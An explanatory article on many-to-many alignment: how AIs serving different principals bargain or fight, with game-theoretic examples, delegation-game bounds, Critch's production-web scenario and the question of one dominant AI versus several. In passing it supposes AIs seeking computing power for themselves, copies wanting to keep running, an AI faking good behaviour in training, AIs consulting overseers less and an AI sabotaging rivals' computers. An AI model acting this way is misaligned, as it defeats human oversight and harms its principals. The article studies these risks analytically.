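# Many-to-many alignment: will powerful AIs with differing values cooperate or fight?

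## One AI for many people, or many AIs with differing values

Many-to-many alignment is the problem of getting good joint results from many AI systems with differing values, in a world of many people. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and it takes much of its theory from economics and the study of bargaining and war. While most alignment research starts from one AI system and one person or organisation, many-to-many alignment starts from several systems that have to deal with one another.

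Suppose two neighbouring states have each handed their mining, energy supply and much of their defence to an AI system more capable than any human official. Engineers have succeeded in making each AI want what its own government wants. A field of rare metals lies on the seabed between the states, in waters neither governs, and each AI wants the metals for its own state. The AIs could split the field and trade later if one needed more than its half. They could also race to strip it, arm their mining fleets and sabotage each other's ships, and each end up with less metal than a split would have given it, perhaps along with a war that neither government wanted. In its simplest form, the question of many-to-many alignment is whether AIs this capable would split the field or fight over it.

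### Four cases of delegation

The usual vocabulary comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 paper by two AI researchers, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger, then at Montreal. They describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They classify delegation by the number of people and the number of systems involved, always listing the people first.

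- Single/single: one person, one AI system. A shopkeeper has a program that orders her stock.
- Single/multi: one person, several AI systems. A delivery firm, which acts as one party, runs a fleet of drones.
- Multi/single: several people, one AI system. A city council puts one system in charge of the water supply.
- Multi/multi: several people, several AI systems. Critch and Krueger's own example comes from the road. When two self-driving cars meet, the encounter has at least four parties, the cars and a passenger in each, and each car has to respect the other vehicle while looking after its own passenger well enough to keep him as a customer.

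North and South are a multi/multi case. In "many-to-one" and "many-to-many", the first word gives the number of people and the last gives the number of AI systems, the same order as in "multi/multi". "Multi-multi" is the more common name for the many-to-many case. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he began using these labels in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, because his students kept sliding from one scenario to another without noticing.

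Both the human parties and the AI systems can be hard to count. A government is made up of thousands of people, but Critch and Krueger let an institution count as one party if its members agree enough, and it is organised enough, that an AI system could treat it as a single human. They leave open when that holds. North's government might well not qualify if its trade ministry and its admirals want different things from the same AI. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when each has fast links among its own sensors, processors and actuators and only slow links to the rest. By that standard, a thousand copies of one model on a thousand scattered machines could be a thousand systems, even if the maker sells them as one product.

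One case can also lead to another. Suppose a company builds one powerful system that does exactly what the company wants. Outsiders will want a share in it, and the founders may fall out over its use once they see how much is at stake. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that soon after somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for more people to share control of it and for more such systems to appear. A strong enough leader might be able to counteract these incentives, so the thesis doesn't by itself rule out a world with one dominant system.

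In their account, delegation has three parts, which they illustrate with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Comprehension means that Alice knows roughly how Bob works and what he can do. Instruction means that she gets across to him what she wants. Control means that she can stop him if both of these fail, for example by cancelling his building pass or firing him. For an AI system, control means that people can shut it down, repair it or otherwise take charge of the situation again.

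Understanding, instructing and controlling AI all get harder as more parties join. A council that oversees one AI may need to discuss its performance where the AI cannot listen in, because a member who suspects a fault may otherwise keep quiet. The council also has to decide who can shut the AI down. Critch and Krueger consider one rule that requires everyone's consent and another that lets any member order a shutdown. A second AI with a different owner creates different kinds of difficulties. South's officials want to understand North's AI, but North has reasons to keep its workings secret. An instruction that suits North may interfere with South's people and machines, and South has no off switch for North's AI. Either state could also quietly modify its own system in a way that makes a previously safe arrangement unsafe.

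### Combining values, and dealing with rivals

When several people share one AI, somebody has to decide what it should aim at, and the people may not agree. Imagine three council members who must choose between a reservoir, a pipeline and a desalination plant. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the pipeline, then the plant, then the reservoir; the third prefers the plant, then the reservoir, then the pipeline. Two of the three prefer the reservoir to the pipeline, two prefer the pipeline to the plant, and two prefer the plant to the reservoir. Even if an AI knew all three rankings and wanted to follow the majority, a majority would prefer another option to whichever one it picked. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, starts from puzzles like this.

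Ordinary AI products already raise the problem. A principal is a person, group or institution on whose behalf an AI acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one AI agent usually has several principals: the developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator and the end user. When their interests conflict, engineering alone will not resolve it, because somebody has to choose whose interests come first.

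North and South have a different problem, because even if both governments had perfectly clear and settled aims, the best thing for each AI to do about the seabed would still depend on what the other did. Game theory is the study of such choices. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that belong to different owners, distinguishes the two situations by who has authority over the agents. In a single-principal system, every agent answers to the same principal, possibly through a supervising program. In a multi-principal system, at least two independent principals each have their own agent, and none has authority over the others' agents. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree in a multi-principal system, nobody has the authority to settle the matter, and either agent may have an incentive to misreport the facts.

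*MPAC* deals with software agents that work together on shared tasks, but its distinction also applies to states, where it matters more. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave the example of Uber's and Waymo's cars. A country that allows these cars on its roads can set one rule for all of them. No regulator could do the same across countries, and he expects cooperation among the AI systems of rival stakeholders to be much harder to arrange at that level.

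Researchers already treat the two problems separately. Shallow Review's *Multi-agent first*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists nine papers under a heading on whom AI should align with and twelve under another on tools for aligning several AIs with one another. Real multi/multi cases involve both problems. North's citizens disagree among themselves about what their AI should do before it ever meets South's. (Formal models that put principals and their AIs into one game are called delegation games.) But citizens could disagree in this way even in a world with one AI, while dealings between AIs require several.

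The AIs' differing values matter here, not just their number. Two of the delivery firm's drones, for example, might each have to carry medicine to one of two villages while their radio link is down. If both fly to the eastern village, the western one gets nothing. This can happen even though both drones have the same aim and know it, because the shared aim doesn't tell either of them which way to go. Critch and Krueger worry about larger failures of this kind, in which many machines serving one institution together pollute too much or use too much energy. They also worry about the opposite, a fleet so well coordinated that it could bargain collectively with governments.

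They suggest a standard mathematical model for such fleets, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several units each see only part of the situation and choose their own actions, and one common reward measures how well they all do. Because the drones share a single reward, none can gain by another's loss, and none has any reason to lie, threaten or hold out for a better deal. Fixing the radio, or giving the drones a rule in advance ("the lower serial number goes east"), solves their problem. A better radio link between North's AI and South's AI would help less, since either might have reasons to send false reports over it.

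The language of delegation fits poorly when an AI pursues goals that nobody gave it, because it then has a principal in name only. Suppose North's engineers failed, and North's AI pursues something nobody in North asked for, such as ever more computing power for itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents could plausibly develop sub-goals that diverge from the goals people assigned to them. It cites experiments from 2025 in which, on its reading, AI agents had developed goals that nobody had given them. A superhuman AI with stable aims of its own would go far beyond those results, and the experiments don't show that one will emerge.

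This changes little for South's AI, which still faces a capable rival that wants the metals and can still threaten that rival or make a deal with it. But North's people no longer gain anything when "their" AI strikes a good bargain. Many-to-many alignment therefore includes AIs that serve nobody as well as AIs that serve their principals faithfully. If every AI served nobody, even a perfect peace among them might leave people with nothing.

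### Critch's objection to the term

Critch dislikes the phrase "multi-multi alignment". He and Krueger built their work around delegation partly because they doubted that "alignment" extends to many parties. They thought it at least fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one stakeholder, but much less clear what it means with several stakeholders. Having several AI systems adds a further ambiguity, because "aligned" could mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholder or that all the systems taken together are aligned. North's and South's AIs could each serve their own government perfectly and still start a war between them, which would make them aligned in the first sense but badly misaligned in the second.

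In the Future of Life Institute interview he went further and said that the concept of multi-multi alignment "almost doesn't make sense". To align a system with values, one must say which values, and stakeholders with different values do not share a single set. Some people, he observed, would accept a one per cent chance of dying in exchange for double the lifespan, and others would refuse. If AI systems made some people rich very fast while others became poor very fast, the systems would be aligned for some of those people but not for others. He wanted that debate to take place, but separately from the question of whether AI technology led to human extinction. Nobody has to settle whose values count to answer the extinction question, and almost everybody prefers the same answer.

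The objection seems right against the ambitious reading of many-to-many alignment, on which all AIs would be fitted to the values of humanity, because humanity has no single set of values. A good rule for combining people's values would mostly shift the disagreement to the choice of rule, since people will disagree about that for much the same reasons that they disagree about the values.

Despite the objection, we can still ask a narrower question, which is whether the AIs avoid outcomes that all of them would regret, or that people would regret. We don't need a common set of values to answer this for the AIs. If there was another outcome within their reach that every AI would have preferred by its own aims, something has gone wrong, whatever those aims are. For people, the question works best where they largely agree, as they do about extinction (Critch's own test) and war between great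 powers, and it becomes less reliable as their views diverge.

A drawback of the narrower question is that it barely addresses who gets how much. An arrangement that gives North almost the whole seabed field could pass, so long as no other arrangement would suit both AIs better. That is a weak standard for anyone who thinks alignment should include fairness, but the question can be answered without first settling what humanity wants.

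### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory can define "an outcome that all of them would regret" precisely. It gives each party a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the party prefers that outcome. Utilities also represent preferences about risk. An AI that assigns utilities of 9, 6 and 3 to three outcomes is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin for the other two, because the average of 9 and 3 is 6. Having utilities doesn't make an AI selfish. If North's AI cares about the fishermen of South, its utilities already reflect what happens to them. One AI's utilities can't be compared with another's, because doubling all of South's utilities would leave the preferences they represent unchanged.

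Each AI now chooses between two policies for the seabed field. It can share, mining its own half and sending no armed ships, or it can grab, arming its fleet and taking whatever it can. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice, and nobody can enforce a promise between them. The numbers below are invented, with North's utility first in each pair.

| | South's AI shares | South's AI grabs |
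|---|---|---|
| North's AI shares | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| North's AI grabs | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If South's AI shares, North's AI gets 6 by sharing and 9 by grabbing. If South's AI grabs, North's AI gets 1 by sharing and 3 by grabbing. Grabbing is better in both cases, so North's AI does not need to guess what South's will do. The same holds for South's AI. Both therefore grab and get 3 each, though each would have got 6 if both had shared.

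This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

The outcome in which both AIs grab is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. If either North's or South's AI alone switched to sharing, it would drop from 3 to 1. No other outcome in the table is a Nash equilibrium. If both share, either AI can go from 6 to 9 by grabbing. If only one shares, it can go from 1 to 3 by grabbing too.

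The same outcome is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another possible outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none. Here, 6 for each is better for both. Researchers who study conflict among AIs use the word "conflict" for inefficient outcomes among parties with different aims, so it covers a wasteful race for metals as well as a war. The cell with 9 for North and 1 for South is efficient, since any change that helps South leaves North worse off, so the narrower question does not rule out this lopsided division.

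Neither AI made a mistake in getting to 3 and 3. More intelligence would not have directly helped, because a smarter AI facing the same table would only see sooner that grabbing is its better choice. To do better, the two would have to change their situation, perhaps with a binding promise, or with a long future of dealings in which an AI that grabbed now would lose the other's trust. Much of the disagreement about AI conflict is over whether very capable AIs could reliably make such changes.

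A prisoner's dilemma can have more than two parties. Critch described competition between countries that burn fossil fuels as "just a big prisoner's dilemma". Suppose there are a hundred countries, and each gains 2 from polluting but does 0.05 of harm to every country, including itself. Whatever the others do, a country is 1.95 better off if it pollutes than if it doesn't. But when all hundred pollute, each gains 2 and suffers 5. They all end up 3 worse off than if nobody had polluted, although no country wanted that result and none could have prevented it alone.

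North and South are in what game theorists call a mixed-motive situation, where the parties' aims are neither identical nor wholly opposed. Both AIs prefer 6 each to 3 each, which gives them a reason to cooperate, but each would most like to grab while the other shares. Two AIs playing chess for a prize have no such reason to cooperate, because whatever one loses the other wins. The drones with the broken radio can both do worse than they need to, but their aims don't conflict. Taking away the option to grab would not remove all the conflict between North and South. If one half of the field were richer, the two AIs would still have to settle which state gets it, and each could refuse to start mining until the other gave way.

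## Why aligning each AI with its own principal is not enough

In the seabed example, North's and South's engineers succeeded in making each AI want what its own government wanted, yet each side got 3 when it could have had 6. A sceptic might reply that somebody picked those numbers to make the point. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines more generally what has to go right for people to do well when each of them has an AI acting for them, and how much they can lose if any part of it goes wrong.

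A delegation game consists of two games played with the same choices. Only the AIs choose, and each AI acts for one principal. Every outcome has a utility for each AI in the agents' game and for each principal in the principals' game. If an AI wants something its principal doesn't want, its utilities differ from its principal's.

### Two cars and two roads

In their main example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and can take either a motorway or a slower road along the beach. A car gets a payoff of 6 from the motorway and 2 from the beach road. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. The passengers have their own preferences. In each pair below, the first number belongs to the first car or its passenger.

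| First car | Second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If the second car takes the motorway, the first gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beach road. If the second takes the beach road, the first gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. The same payoffs apply to the second car, so the motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, and both take it and get 3. No other outcome of a single trip would give both cars more. But if they took turns on the motorway, each would get 6 one day and 2 the next, an average of 4.

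The passengers get 2 and 3 when both cars take the motorway. Both would most like the first car to take the beach road and the second the motorway, which gives them 4 and 6. Taking turns would raise their averages to 3.5 and 4.5, still less than 4 and 6. The first car takes the motorway because it doesn't share its passenger's liking for the sea. If someone corrected that one fault, it would take the beach road and leave the motorway to the second car, and both passengers would get their favourite outcome without the cars having to cooperate.

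So in this example, aligning each car with its passenger would be enough, because the passengers happen to want different roads. If both passengers had wanted the motorway as much as the cars do, perfect alignment would have put them both in the traffic jam.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control, or how well an AI serves its own principal, from cooperation, or how well the AIs do together. They divide each into alignment (what the AIs want) and capabilities (how good they are at getting it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

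Individual alignment compares an AI's preferences with its principal's. Since different utilities can represent the same preferences, the two sets of numbers first need a common scale. In the worked example, the researchers shift and shrink each set until it runs from −1 to 1. They then find the outcome on which car and passenger differ most, and individual alignment is 1 minus half that difference. For the first car, the largest difference comes when it takes the beach road and the other car takes the motorway. The passenger's rescaled utility for this is 1 and the car's is −1/3. The difference is 4/3, so the first car's alignment is 1/3. The second car, which mostly agrees with its passenger, scores 5/6. (Their general results need a slightly different way of measuring distance, under which only exactly opposite preferences score 0.)

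Individual capability measures how well an AI responds to the others' choices, on a scale from 0 for its worst available response to 1 for its best. A car that could score anywhere from 2 to 3, and averages 2.9, has a capability of 0.9.

Collective alignment measures how much the AIs want the same things. It compares each AI's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about their total utility, and gives more weight to AIs with larger utilities. Identical preferences score 1. The two cars score 1/3 because they compete for the motorway but both want to avoid the jam on the beach road.

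Collective capability measures how much of the loss from selfish choices the AIs avoid. For AIs that make no mistakes individually, it is the fraction they close of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best average they could achieve. The cars' only equilibrium gives them an average of 3, and the best average is 4. Cars that reach 3.5 have a collective capability of 0.5, and cars that take turns have 1. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the best achievable average from the ideal of 6, which would require each car to have the motorway to itself at the same time.

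The researchers deliberately define this last measure without specifying how the AIs cooperate, which might be by exchanging promises, following a norm or answering to an institution. That makes it useful for working out why a group did badly, but we can't use it to predict whether two AIs will cooperate, because somebody has to know what they achieve before scoring them.

The researchers also prove that the measures are independent. Even when three of them are fixed, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. An AI can therefore be perfectly aligned with its principal and hopeless at cooperating. The proof shows only that this is mathematically possible. In practice, AIs that are very good at pursuing their aims might usually be good at striking deals too.

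### How much perfect control can lose

Lemma 2 of the paper shows that principals can lose almost all of the achievable value even when every AI is perfectly aligned with its principal and always makes its best response. Its proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with an adjustable number *x*. If both AIs cooperate, each principal gets 1 − *x*/2. If both defect, each gets *x*/2. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. As with the seabed, both AIs defect in the only equilibrium. When *x* is 0.02, each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. That is a loss of 0.98 on a scale where the worst conceivable average is 0 and the ideal is 1, and a small enough *x* brings the loss as close to 1 as we like.

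This can happen even when the two principals want almost exactly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a version of the Traveller's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players picks a step on a ladder. They do well if both pick the top step, but either can gain a little by going one step below the other. Once both are on the second step, each has the same reason to go to the third, and so on to the bottom, which is the only equilibrium. With 99 steps, the principals get 0.99 each at the top and only 0.01 each at the bottom, even though their AIs serve them perfectly and their utilities never differ by more than 0.03 in any outcome.

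Small mistakes can do similar damage. In another of the paper's games, the only equilibrium gives both players their ideal result of 1. But if each AI accepts 90 per cent of what it could get, given the other's choice, both may settle on a poor option that gives them 0.009 each. The best response to the other's poor option would give only 0.01, so 0.009 meets the 90 per cent threshold. Each AI has an individual capability of 0.9, but together they lose more than 99 per cent of what was available. The researchers add that many games are much less fragile.

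These results establish only possibility. A lemma that begins "there exists a game" doesn't show how often real AIs will face one, and Lemma 2 assumes that the AIs can't change the game. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that agents with better cooperative capabilities would not be facing a real Prisoner's Dilemma in the first place. Someone who expects superhuman AIs to be very good at making binding agreements can therefore accept the proof and still expect North and South to split the seabed.

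Even when the AIs cooperate perfectly, they can fail to get the best average outcome for their principals. Suppose North's AI has exactly North's preferences, but its utilities are three times as large as North's, and the two AIs agree to do whatever gives the highest total of their own utilities. If both share the seabed, that total is 18 + 6 = 24. If North's AI grabs while South's shares, it is 27 + 1 = 28. The AIs therefore agree that North's will grab, and the governments get 9 and 1 instead of 6 and 6. In effect, the larger numbers give North more weight in the bargain. The result is still efficient, but the governments' average has fallen from 6 to 5. To guarantee the best average for the principals, the researchers therefore also require the AIs' bargain to give each principal the weight it has in the principals' own average.

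That condition also shows that the whole approach assumes we can compare the principals' utilities. Their average is meaningless otherwise, and preferences alone don't let us make the comparison. The Prisoner's Dilemma in Lemma 2 would be bad on any scale, since both principals would prefer the cooperative outcome, but the 9 and 1 is a loss only if we already think North and South should count equally.

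### The bounds and the experiments

The paper's main theorem puts a ceiling on what the principals can lose. In simplified notation:

*L* ≤ *M* + *r* × [*E* + (1 − *C*) × *G*] + *R*

Here *L* is how far the principals' average falls short of the best they could have had. *M* depends on how far the AIs' goals differ from their principals' goals, and is zero when every AI is perfectly aligned. *E* is the extra loss the AIs' individual mistakes can cause. *C* is their collective capability, and *G* is the gap between their best average and their worst equilibrium. The number *r* converts the AIs' utilities to the scale of the principals', and *R* allows for unequal weights of the kind that gave North its 9.

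If North's and South's AIs are perfectly aligned, make no mistakes and use their governments' own utilities, then *M*, *E* and *R* are all zero and *r* is 1. The gap *G* is 6 − 3 = 3, so the governments can lose at most 3 × (1 − *C*). Any loss then depends on whether their AIs can cooperate, and better alignment can't reduce it further.

A second bound limits the gap between the ideal average and the best achievable one to a constant times 1 minus the collective alignment. Even with perfect cooperation, two cars can't both have an empty motorway at the same moment, but the more the AIs' wishes coincide, the less anyone has to give up.

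Sourbut and colleagues then checked the bounds on randomly generated games. In one set of runs, they held three measures at 0.9 and moved the fourth from 0 to 1, testing 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. For each game, they worked out which outcomes the AIs' capabilities allowed and took the average result for the principals. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capabilities in these games, and low collective alignment limited how well the principals could do even when the other measures were nearly ideal. The researchers attributed the greater effect of alignment to how easy it is to coordinate when there are so few outcomes. Further runs with up to a thousand outcomes showed the same pattern, though the bounds were looser in the larger games.

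The researchers set the level of cooperation themselves and calculated what followed, without using any AI systems. The experiments therefore support the algebra but provide little evidence about how well real AIs would cooperate.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures using only a sample of outcomes from 100 random games. Alignment proved far easier to estimate than capabilities. If two AIs always cooperate equally badly, an observer may never see the better outcome they missed. Watching an AI act alone also can't reveal how it will do alongside others. A developer who has thoroughly tested one system in isolation may therefore know a lot about its aims but very little about how it will deal with a rival.

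### Conflict that no principal would endorse

Besides picking moves in fixed games, AIs can negotiate, ask their principals for instructions and look for ways out of a bad situation. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider such AIs in three posts that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published in 2022. They ask whether intent alignment, where each AI is trying to do what its principal wants, is enough to prevent what they call unendorsed conflict. Conflict is unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection.

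This definition leaves out wars that the principals want. If North's government has thought it over and still prefers to fight, the problem lies with the government, and no change to its AI's bargaining skills will fix it. The definition also refers to what principals would have endorsed when they deployed the AI, not what they say just before the fighting starts, because by then the AI may have changed their minds.

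On their account, intent-aligned AIs get into such a conflict only if two things go wrong together. The AI must either lack some ability it needs for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants in a dispute, and asking the principal must fail to correct the problem. For example, North's AI might misjudge how bad North's people would consider a naval clash, or how they would want to reason about a hard bargain. Normally it would check with them before doing anything irreversible, since it is trying to do what they want.

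They describe several ways checking could fail. An earlier catastrophe might have left North's officials unable to step in. The AI might have advised them for years and unintentionally distorted the judgement it now relies on. Or the crucial decision might already have been made. If North and South rushed out systems that couldn't make believable promises or show each other what they knew, the AIs might be stuck with a design that they and their governments regret.

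It is unclear how likely any of this is. The three authors expect people to disagree about quantities, such as how probable these conflicts are and how much specific measures would help, but they don't give estimates. Their scenarios also differ from Lemma 2 because the AIs make a choice their own principals would have rejected. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, two governments might well endorse grabbing, since it leaves each better off no matter what the other does, though they would regret having got into that position.

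They also consider the objection that people could build intent-aligned AIs first and let those AIs work out how to avoid conflict. They largely accept it. They think researchers should put off work that AI assistants could do later and concentrate on preventing mistakes that might become permanent before the assistants can help, such as a bad commitment made early on.

Conversely, they argue that people might reduce conflict even if intent alignment fails. For example, suppose two AI systems each guard a vault and report whether the contents are safe. Their overseers train them together and keep whichever earns the higher reward. A system can win by doing well or by making the other do badly, so the training may produce a system that wants its rival to fail as an end in itself. The overseers can foresee this without knowing what else the system will come to want. If they stop rewarding the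 systems for beating each other, they remove that source of spite, whether or not either system ends up reporting truthfully.

This idea is appealing because leaving out a contest that rewards sabotage is a fairly crude change, while getting an AI's aims exactly right may be very hard. The change has to come early, though, because once a misaligned system understands that it is in training and behaves well for that reason, its rewards may no longer shape its aims. The argument also assumes that spite learned in training extends to others, since a grudge against one training partner matters much less than a general wish to harm whoever the AI is dealing with. Clifton and his co-authors offer human evolution as an analogy, since competition among our ancestors may have left us with both altruism and spite, but they report no experiment that tests the idea on AI.

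### The production web

Critch tells a story in which a world of many AIs could end in human extinction. Companies adopt AI management software, and the more automated ones make deals faster and win business from the rest. Automated materials, construction and utility companies begin trading mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Board members worry that they no longer understand what their companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut down. The companies go on producing, and farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run short.

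Other alignment researchers objected that this was a story about misaligned AI. They asked why AIs that served their companies' shareholders would want to maximise production. A faithful AI chief executive might automate everything and trade with the other firms, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted and tell the board plainly what was happening. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure it as the story's machines work to secure electricity. The critics asked Critch to identify the decision at which an aligned executive would stop serving its owners, and what it would gain by doing so.

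They allowed that competition might force companies to reinvest heavily, but they thought a company could do so and still let its owners decide what the accumulated wealth was for. Looking after people would take a very small share of what an automated economy could produce, so an AI that did this would hardly fall behind.

Critch replied that his critics were treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. Small shortfalls can compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. In his scenario, the board has told its AI to move faster because rival companies are moving faster. The AI obeys, consults the board less often and makes more compromises that the board wishes were unnecessary. The other boards give their AIs the same instruction. All the boards would prefer a slower race but fail to agree on one. Critch admitted that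 he should have described this more plainly as a failure of bargaining.

He also accepted that in the long run people would be cheap to support. He worried about the early stages, when firms that pursue only growth could quickly overtake firms with other goals. He wanted more work on fairness, transparency and systems with many agents, but he would not call any of it alignment research.

The critics seem right about the story as Critch told it. In the story, the machines eventually keep the factories supplied while the machines' owners suffocate, and Critch never identifies the step at which an AI that cared about its owners would choose this. His multiplication doesn't identify it either, because it assumes that small errors compound uncorrected.

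But Critch did identify a way for competition to make alignment worse. A board that would supervise its AI closely if it had no rivals may stop when supervision loses it business. Each AI may then drift from its owners' wishes, and an observer who looked at one company at a time would see separate cases of misalignment but not the competition that caused them.

The oxygen could also run out even if every AI were faithful to its shareholders, just as a hundred countries can each gain by polluting and all end up worse off. Each AI would earn its shareholders a little more by using up air that everybody breathes, and restraint by one company would barely slow the loss. This is a many-player version of Lemma 2. It happens only if the companies' AIs fail to agree on a limit even though every shareholder's life depends on one, and Critch's critics find it hard to believe that very capable and faithful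 AIs would fail at that. One of them suggested that AIs that were bad at cooperating would have reason to redesign themselves if they thought the others might do the same. Critch thinks people are on course to fail at such bargains without substantial new work on how AIs can make them. Neither side offered evidence on how large the reckless firms' early advantage would be, or on whether faithful AIs could reach an agreement before those firms had won.

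## Whether there will be one dominant AI or several

North's and South's AIs need to bargain only because neither can take the seabed by itself. If North's AI could disable South's ships, power stations and computers in an afternoon, it wouldn't need South's agreement on anything. Many-to-many alignment matters most in a multipolar world, where several AI systems or groups hold power and none can overrule the rest. The alternative is a singleton, one decision-maker that no rival can overrule.

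In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superhuman AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to take control of the whole world. His answer depends mainly on how the leader's margin over its nearest rival compares with the time an AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days and the rival is months behind, the leader will probably complete it before the rival begins.

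A power with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. A democratic world government would count as a singleton if nobody could overrule it, so a singleton doesn't have to be an AI or a tyrant.

### Counting the powers

Critch and Krueger count AI systems by how closely their parts are linked, but to count powers, we have to look at aims. If a thousand copies of one model all want North to have the metals, and each would step aside for a copy better placed to get them, they are one power. If one copy serves North and an identical copy serves South, they are two powers, because even if both aim to "do what my government wants", they have different governments.

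Copies of an AI can become rivals even if their principals are not rivals. If each copy wants to keep itself running and there is only enough electricity for one, their aims conflict.

Three AI companies that take orders from the same government may count as a single power. Most owners of AI systems will not count as powers, because someone else can overrule them.

### What decides the number

How much a lead in time matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose we measure a developer's ability by how much research its AIs do in a day, and the leader reaches every level four months before its rival. The leader's AIs would do about 1.26 times (2^(4/12)) as much research per day as its rival's if ability doubles every year, and 16 times (2^4) as much if it doubles every month. A 26 per cent advantage would rarely let one power overrule another, but a sixteenfold advantage might.

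In both cases the ratio stays the same while the doubling continues. It may change if AIs do more of the research themselves, because their ability then affects how fast they improve. This can be modelled by assuming that ability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*p*.

- If *p* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, as in the example above.
- If *p* is 1/2, ability grows with the square of time, and the lead gradually stops mattering. After a year, a leader four months ahead has 2.25 times its rival's ability (12² against 8²). After five years it has only 1.15 times as much (60² against 56²).
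- If *p* is 2, ability heads for infinity at a definite date, and the lead matters more and more. Two months before the leader reaches that date, its rival is still six months away and has a third of its ability. Three days before, the leader is about 40 times as able.

Shortages of chips and electricity would limit real growth long before it became infinite, and nobody knows what *p* would be. It may be low, since developers already have to keep multiplying training resources to get the same improvement each time. Training a new model can also take three to six months, so a leader four months ahead might gain only one extra generation. But AIs might improve the software around a model, or learn as they work, without waiting for a new training run.

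A lead also shrinks when the leader's work spreads to rivals. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, gets in one day a model that took the leader months to develop. The rival still needs enough chips to run it on a large scale, and the leader will already be working on the next model. Methods spread more slowly, through published papers and staff who change jobs.

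The leader then has to turn better AI into control over its rivals before they catch up. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long, but sabotage could be much faster. The leader's AI might break into the computers where rivals train their models, then delete the models or plant faults that nobody notices for months. However, the rivals would have AIs only slightly worse than the leader's to defend them, and they wouldn't have to work in secret.

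A small lead may be decisive if attack is much easier than defence, but even a large lead may not be enough if defence is easier. Better computer security therefore makes it more likely that there will be several powers rather than one. It protects people from a misaligned AI, but it also makes it harder for a well-behaved leader to disable a dangerous rival.

Governments could raise or lower the number of contenders. Merging a country's laboratories would remove some and might lengthen the merged project's lead, while forcing the leading laboratory to share its methods would keep more in the race. Governments might also respond to a rival's lead with force. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a Foresight Institute book chapter on how human institutions could take in artificial intelligences, warns that states may attack first if they merely believe a rival is about to take over.

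### How close the developers are

The leading developers' models are currently close in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

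These figures count models, so they exaggerate how often the lead passes from one company to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months without a break. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In its June 2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score was uncertain by several points, so the two were effectively tied.

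Newer models had overtaken both by November 2026. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, so the same two companies still lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in its separate index when OpenAI released the model that autumn.

Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can convert gaps in points into rough gaps in time. In the June figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or about five months. Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was eight points behind, or about seven months. That matches Epoch AI's earlier finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period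 was American.

Two developers with similar models can still differ greatly in power, because the one with more chips can run more copies. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If both ran the same model, Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies. These are only two sites, so the ratio between China's and the United States' total capacity may be different.

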